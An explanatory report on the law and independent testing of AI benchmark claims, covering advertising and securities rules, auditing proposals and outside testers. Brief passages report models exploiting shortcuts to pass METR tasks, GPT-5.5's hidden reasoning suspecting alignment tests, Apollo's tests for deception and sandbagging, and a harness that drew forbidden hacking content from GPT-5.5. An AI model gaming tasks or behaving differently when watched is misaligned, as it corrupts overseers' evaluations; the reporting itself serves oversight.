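The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy from the 1980s, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. If the advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the advertiser must have that proof. The policy covers benchmark scores in advertisements, but it doesn't require the company to publish the evidence.

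In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, a small company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool had been built for academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. The 98% figure, like GPT-4's percentile, may have been sound for a different population. Workado settled by accepting an order that requires it to have reliable evidence for future claims, so no court decided how much evidence is enough.

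Texas went further in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state's attorney general considered such figures probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the result. Those disclosures are close to what an outsider needs to check a score, but the agreement binds only Pieces.

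EU law is stricter about comparisons with competitors. A directive permits comparative advertising only if it objectively compares features that are "verifiable". In *Lidl v Colruyt* (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how they can examine them. This rule would probably require a developer to disclose the source and conditions of its rivals' scores in a launch table. No court seems to have applied it to AI benchmarks yet.

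In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations. The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists some of the companies' marketing materials. The FTC later confirmed that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. The marketing materials could include launch posts, but nothing public suggests that the agency is examining benchmark scores.

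States can bring similar cases under their own laws. The California Attorney General stresses in a legal advisory that the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, is deliberately broad and applies to AI. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. These suits are about safety and harm, and apparently not about model scores.

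### Securities law

American investors who lose money because of a company's false statement can sue if the statement would matter to a reasonable investor and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. The rule also covers sales of shares in private companies, such as OpenAI. Investors don't have to prove intent if the false statement is in the registration statement that a company files before going public. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is now subject to both rules.

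No court appears to have decided a securities case about a benchmark score. The nearest precedent is probably a 2025 settlement between the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Presto had claimed that its AI system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders still required human help.

The law firm Cooley (2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. That implies about 7 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, so most of the increase came in 2024. Cooley expects the new AI statutes to increase the risk of such lawsuits, because they produce detailed records that lawyers can compare with a company's public claims. For example, a shareholder could compare the scores in a system card with those in an investor presentation. A gap of a point or two on GPQA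 Diamond would hardly matter to a reasonable investor, but one as large as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores might, if the company had hidden the lower score and the share price fell when it came out.

### The bar exam claim under these laws

If OpenAI announced GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam today, California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the model, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the law's threshold. A developer making the same claim about a larger model could still leave the bar exam out of its transparency report. The ban on false statements wouldn't apply either, because a rank among law graduates has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. GPT-4 would be above the EU's threshold, so the AI Office could ask how OpenAI arrived at the percentile, but readers of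 the launch post would still have to find the footnote themselves.

However, a large developer could break the state laws if it misrepresented in a risk assessment the finding that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, because that finding bears on biological weapons. The laws might cover some cybersecurity scores for a similar reason.

Even there, the statutes mainly address developers understating what a model can do, while the error in most launch posts is overstatement. Developers have a reason to make a dangerous ability look weak if they want to avoid costly safeguards, and to make a useful one look strong if they want customers.

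Advertising law fits the bar exam claim better. A percentile is a specific factual claim, and OpenAI had some basis for it in Illinois's February chart. The FTC would have to show that reasonable readers took "test takers" to mean test takers in general, and that the difference mattered to customers. The first point seems strong, given the much lower percentile on the July chart. The second is harder to prove because few people choose a chatbot for its rank on the bar exam, although law firms considering Casetext's GPT-4 assistant may well have cared. The FTC doesn't appear to have pursued the claim.

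### Bills before Congress

Federal law could soon replace or add to the state statutes. The FRONTIER Act, announced in July, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about those models and submit to review by independent organisations (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department would license the reviewers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also have moved regulation of the area covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level, according to the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

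Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Two other proposals would do the same. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could directly check a developer's measurements of dangerous abilities. None of the three proposals seems aimed at ordinary capability scores.

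Federal oversight currently relies largely on an accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. It is voluntary and includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for binding rules, but considers the scope and timing of those rules uncertain while Trump is president. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

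## Proposals and programmes for independent testing

The AI statutes mostly concern severe dangers, and so does most outside testing before a model's release. Groups that check ordinary capability scores usually test the publicly available version of a model, and they cover only some of the benchmarks in a launch table. Under the most ambitious proposal for closing this gap, outsiders would run every benchmark a developer reports.

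### Who tests before and after release

The testers with early access include the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the research groups METR and Apollo Research. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Apollo tests models for deception and deliberate underperformance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

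Early access can include material that customers never see. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. In one Apollo test, GPT-5.5 answered correctly despite indications that high scores might block its deployment. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained signs, not visible in its answers, that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

Such tests are not audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older forum post, quotes METR as saying that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and that its early work on them consisted of informal pilots.

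Governments fund the two institutes. METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It is less clear who may publish results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts, rarely make the terms public, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. If no outside report appears, readers can't tell whether nobody tested the model or someone withheld an unfavourable result.

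Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that anyone can pay to use, so they need no permission to publish. Both still get some money from AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Artificial Analysis sells private benchmarking to developers. Its founders said in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that it also sells reports to businesses choosing AI products, and that nobody pays to be on the public site.

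Some capability testing now happens before release too. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis both had results for GPT-6 Astra ready on launch day. Willison quoted Artificial Analysis's score in a post where he described the API as still to come, so the company almost certainly had early access.

These groups cover a small part of what developers publish. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine benchmarks in the company's main index and about a dozen others it runs separately, while Astra's launch tables had 40 rows. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra, compared with OpenAI's 57.9%, a difference of less than one task out of 66. It measured 49.0% for Claude Opus 5, about two tasks below Anthropic's 52.3%. Unless OpenAI shares them, outsiders can't re-run Astra's hallucination test, which OpenAI barely documented, or the private part of GDPval,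 OpenAI's test of professional work.

### What developers ask of outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three functions of third-party assessment. Confirmation checks the developer's own tests by repeating them, reviewing the method or examining whether the results support the conclusion. Robustness assessments test the same claim with methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation adds expertise or staff the developer lacks, and does less to check the developer's claims.

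Repeating a test isn't enough on its own. Martínez confirmed GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam by re-running the test, but he found what was wrong with the percentile only by reviewing the method. But the Forum notes that a review of the method can't catch mistakes in running the test.

Assessors rarely repeat every test, and according to the Forum they more commonly repeat those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The same approach would suit launch tables, where a tester could start with the largest jumps in score. But the Forum's report expressly excludes general performance evaluations, so it offers no plan for checking a coding score or a percentile.

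OpenAI's recommendations of May 2026 apply more directly to capability scores. They distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different harness. The examples in this table come from tests of OpenAI's models:

| Claim | Suitable harness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's API features |
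| One system outperforms another | A shared harness or fixed set of harnesses, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Astra's 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both in ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| Safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest attack that the expected adversary could mount | A custom harness with which the UK institute drew forbidden hacking content from GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators label any comparison between systems with different optimised setups. The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's own launch table three months later needed the same label.

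OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for flaws that a simple re-run would reproduce. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, a figure that a second tester comparing only the scores might have confirmed. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

OpenAI names the open-source version of Codex, its own coding tool, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding models. This could favour OpenAI, because its models probably suit Codex better than its rivals' models do. The recommendations don't address who should pay testers or whether a developer may block publication.

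### Audits with access to internal records

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels that show how much the auditors accepted without checking. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch AI, some of whom could gain work from such a system.

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier developers.
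- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and inspect a model's internals, its training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records. Some of this would help check benchmark claims. For example, an auditor with access to GPT-4's training data could have repeated OpenAI's search of it for bar exam questions.

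To keep auditors independent, the paper also proposes that they disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" would oversee them. Audit findings would lapse once key assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

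The proposed audits verify claims about safety and security, and a false statement about a model's safeguards would be a central concern. They would not normally cover an inflated bar exam percentile.

### Outside runs of every launch benchmark

A proposal from May 2026 would cover all the scores in launch posts and system cards. A developer would give an outside tester access to a checkpoint at least a week before release and list the benchmarks it wanted run. The tester would use a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the tester would run the model with both that harness and the standard method, and report both scores.

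Different testers could specialise in fields such as coding or biosecurity. Ideally they would be non-profits funded by developers, governments and donors. No tester would depend on any single funder, and developers would have no seats on its board. Until these testers existed, developers could agree on shared settings for public benchmarks and jointly sign a report with scores for their current and older models.

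This would have prevented the mismatched task sets and changing settings on SWE-bench Verified. It would also let outsiders run a developer's private benchmark on rival models without publishing the questions. Those models' developers would still receive the prompts on their servers, so they would have to agree not to keep them.

ARC Prize's test of Astra was close to a trial of the proposal, but OpenAI then quoted only the higher of the two scores. The proposal therefore also needs a rule on how developers quote scores. For example, a tester could require any developer that cites the score from the developer's own harness to give the standard score beside it.

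Letting the developer choose the benchmarks is a bigger weakness. It could run 60 tests privately and submit only the 40 that went well. The commitment to publish would stop it from withholding a bad result after submission, but not from leaving out benchmarks on which it had already done badly. Requiring a fixed core of benchmarks, and letting the developer add others, would solve much of this. Someone would have to update the core often, because models now saturate benchmarks within months.

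### Crash tests and company accounts

Supporters of outside testing often point to older industries, such as carmaking. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers initially complained that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. Euro NCAP regularly revises its tests and states that ratings from different periods can't be compared.

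Euro NCAP shows that outside ratings can become important without a legal requirement. But Euro NCAP chooses its crash tests, whereas under the May proposal the developer chooses the benchmarks. A tester can also buy a car from a dealer and know that it is the product customers get, but cannot be sure of this with a model tested through an API, because the developer can change the model at any time.

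Car makers also prepare for known tests. In 2012, the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test involving only a front corner of the car. Just 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models it tested were rated acceptable or better. Similar preparation for known tests may partly explain Astra's much lower score on the new ExploitBench tasks. An independent tester that runs familiar public benchmarks won't avoid this problem.

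Financial auditing is a looser parallel. Auditors check whether a company prepared its accounts according to common accounting rules, which the United States developed after the Great Depression. An AI equivalent would check whether a developer had followed a reporting standard. This is closer to the Forum's idea of confirmation than to having an outsider run every test, and it would probably cost less. But it requires a standard that developers have agreed to follow, and STREAM and NIST's draft are voluntary.

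Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other services. In 2002, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. An AI tester that ranks developers and also sells them private benchmarking has a milder form of the same conflict.

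### Dependence on developers

A tester that depends on developers for money or early access may hesitate to publish unfavourable results. Epoch AI published a low score for o3, which is some evidence against this, but one case doesn't show how often testers withhold such results. Losing early access would also hurt a group whose readers want results on launch day.

A developer could also give the tester a better model than the one it sells. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Latent Space that his company guards against this with a "mystery shopper policy". The company registers accounts under domains other than its own and repeats its tests on the public service. He said that no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors aren't cheating. This description comes from the company itself, but other testers could easily adopt the policy.

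The check can be cheap and quite sensitive if both versions are tested on the same questions. Given the variation between attempts estimated earlier for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, an average of ten runs has a chance error of about 0.4 points. The difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.6 points, so a gap of more than 1.2 points would be statistically significant. At about $16 a run, all 20 runs would cost around $320.

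Two models could get similar GPQA scores without being identical. Meta tuned the experimental Llama 4 Maverick for conversation, which a science test might not have revealed. The tester should therefore repeat the benchmark behind the headline claim, after launch and again after major updates.

### When the tester changes the test

Artificial Analysis combines its benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which it revised one day after Astra's launch and again three days later. On September 3, before the revisions, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. After the first revision, on September 4, Astra ranked second, four points ahead of Sol. After the second, Astra and Fable tied at 53, and Sol scored 47.

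Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to its index during recent launches to keep it stable, but that models were improving too quickly to wait for the next full version. It removed GPQA Diamond because the benchmark was saturated, and doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game.

The choice of tests affected the gap between Astra and Fable. Astra led by 7.0 points on GDP.pdf, a new test of reasoning about long documents, and by 7.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each test counted for 10% of the index in the second revision, so together they gave Astra an advantage of about 1.4 index points, enough to determine which model leads when the totals are this close.

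The revisions don't look designed to help OpenAI. Two Anthropic models ranked ahead of Astra on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that has the largest weight of the additions, at 15%. But a tester that already knows the results when it changes the test can't easily prove that they didn't influence the changes. It could avoid this suspicion by announcing the next version before a major launch, or by publishing both the old and new versions for a few months.

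Artificial Analysis keeps a detailed public version history, which lists four versions that started in September. The history also records errors. For example, the grader for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had stopped programs after 60 seconds and failed some that were correct but slow. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers.

The index's published margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty, because a routine change in grading can move a model's score by more than that margin. In January, the company's founders said that they repeated tests often enough to keep the index within about one point either way, at 95% confidence. In August, the company replaced several of the AI models that grade answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

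Version 5 of the index, released on October 28, put 60% of the weight on tasks that are private or have hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. The Chinese news site attributes this to the new version removing gains that came from tuning models to public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and open models may be weaker at those.

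Private questions also make the tester harder to check. Artificial Analysis wrote, runs and grades two private benchmarks that make up 30% of the index. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve as judges, so an independent score still depends partly on the companies being ranked. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to limit favouritism. It could let an outside reviewer inspect a sample of the private tasks and grades, much as a developer would under the auditing proposals.

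### Secrecy and cost

Developers may not want an unreleased model outside their control for a week. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements from other industries, such as showing sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers in this way. Developers also often change a model in the last days before launch, so a tester given a week's notice would have to label the first result as coming from an early version and test the final version again.

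When Artificial Analysis started, all its testing cost only hundreds of dollars. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the cost of testing reasoning models has since become a problem for startups and academic labs. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $358,000. At maximum effort, a single run cost about $43,000 in each harness. Few universities could pay this much to test every new model, though a leading developer could.

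Testers could save money by checking a random selection of scores. If 4 of the 40 scores in a launch table are wrong, a tester who re-runs 10 of the 40, chosen at random after the developer has submitted its figures, has about a 70% chance of including at least one wrong score. A developer that couldn't predict the selection would have to prepare every score as if someone would check it.

### Adoption by late 2026

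No leading developer appears to have agreed to let outsiders run all the benchmarks it reports at launch. Supporters of outside testing hope that the first to agree would earn a reputation for openness and make its rivals' refusals more noticeable. But a developer whose lead depends on its own test harness has a good reason to refuse. Large customers have more leverage, since a government or company could require outside scores before signing a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for safety audits in public procurement.

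Developers have accepted some independent testing. OpenAI submitted Astra to ARC Prize before launch, and in November Google DeepMind partnered with Artificial Analysis to launch a benchmark of office work with visual files. The software company Zapier, which doesn't compete to build frontier models, supplied the hidden tasks for another part of Artificial Analysis's index. On December 1, Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
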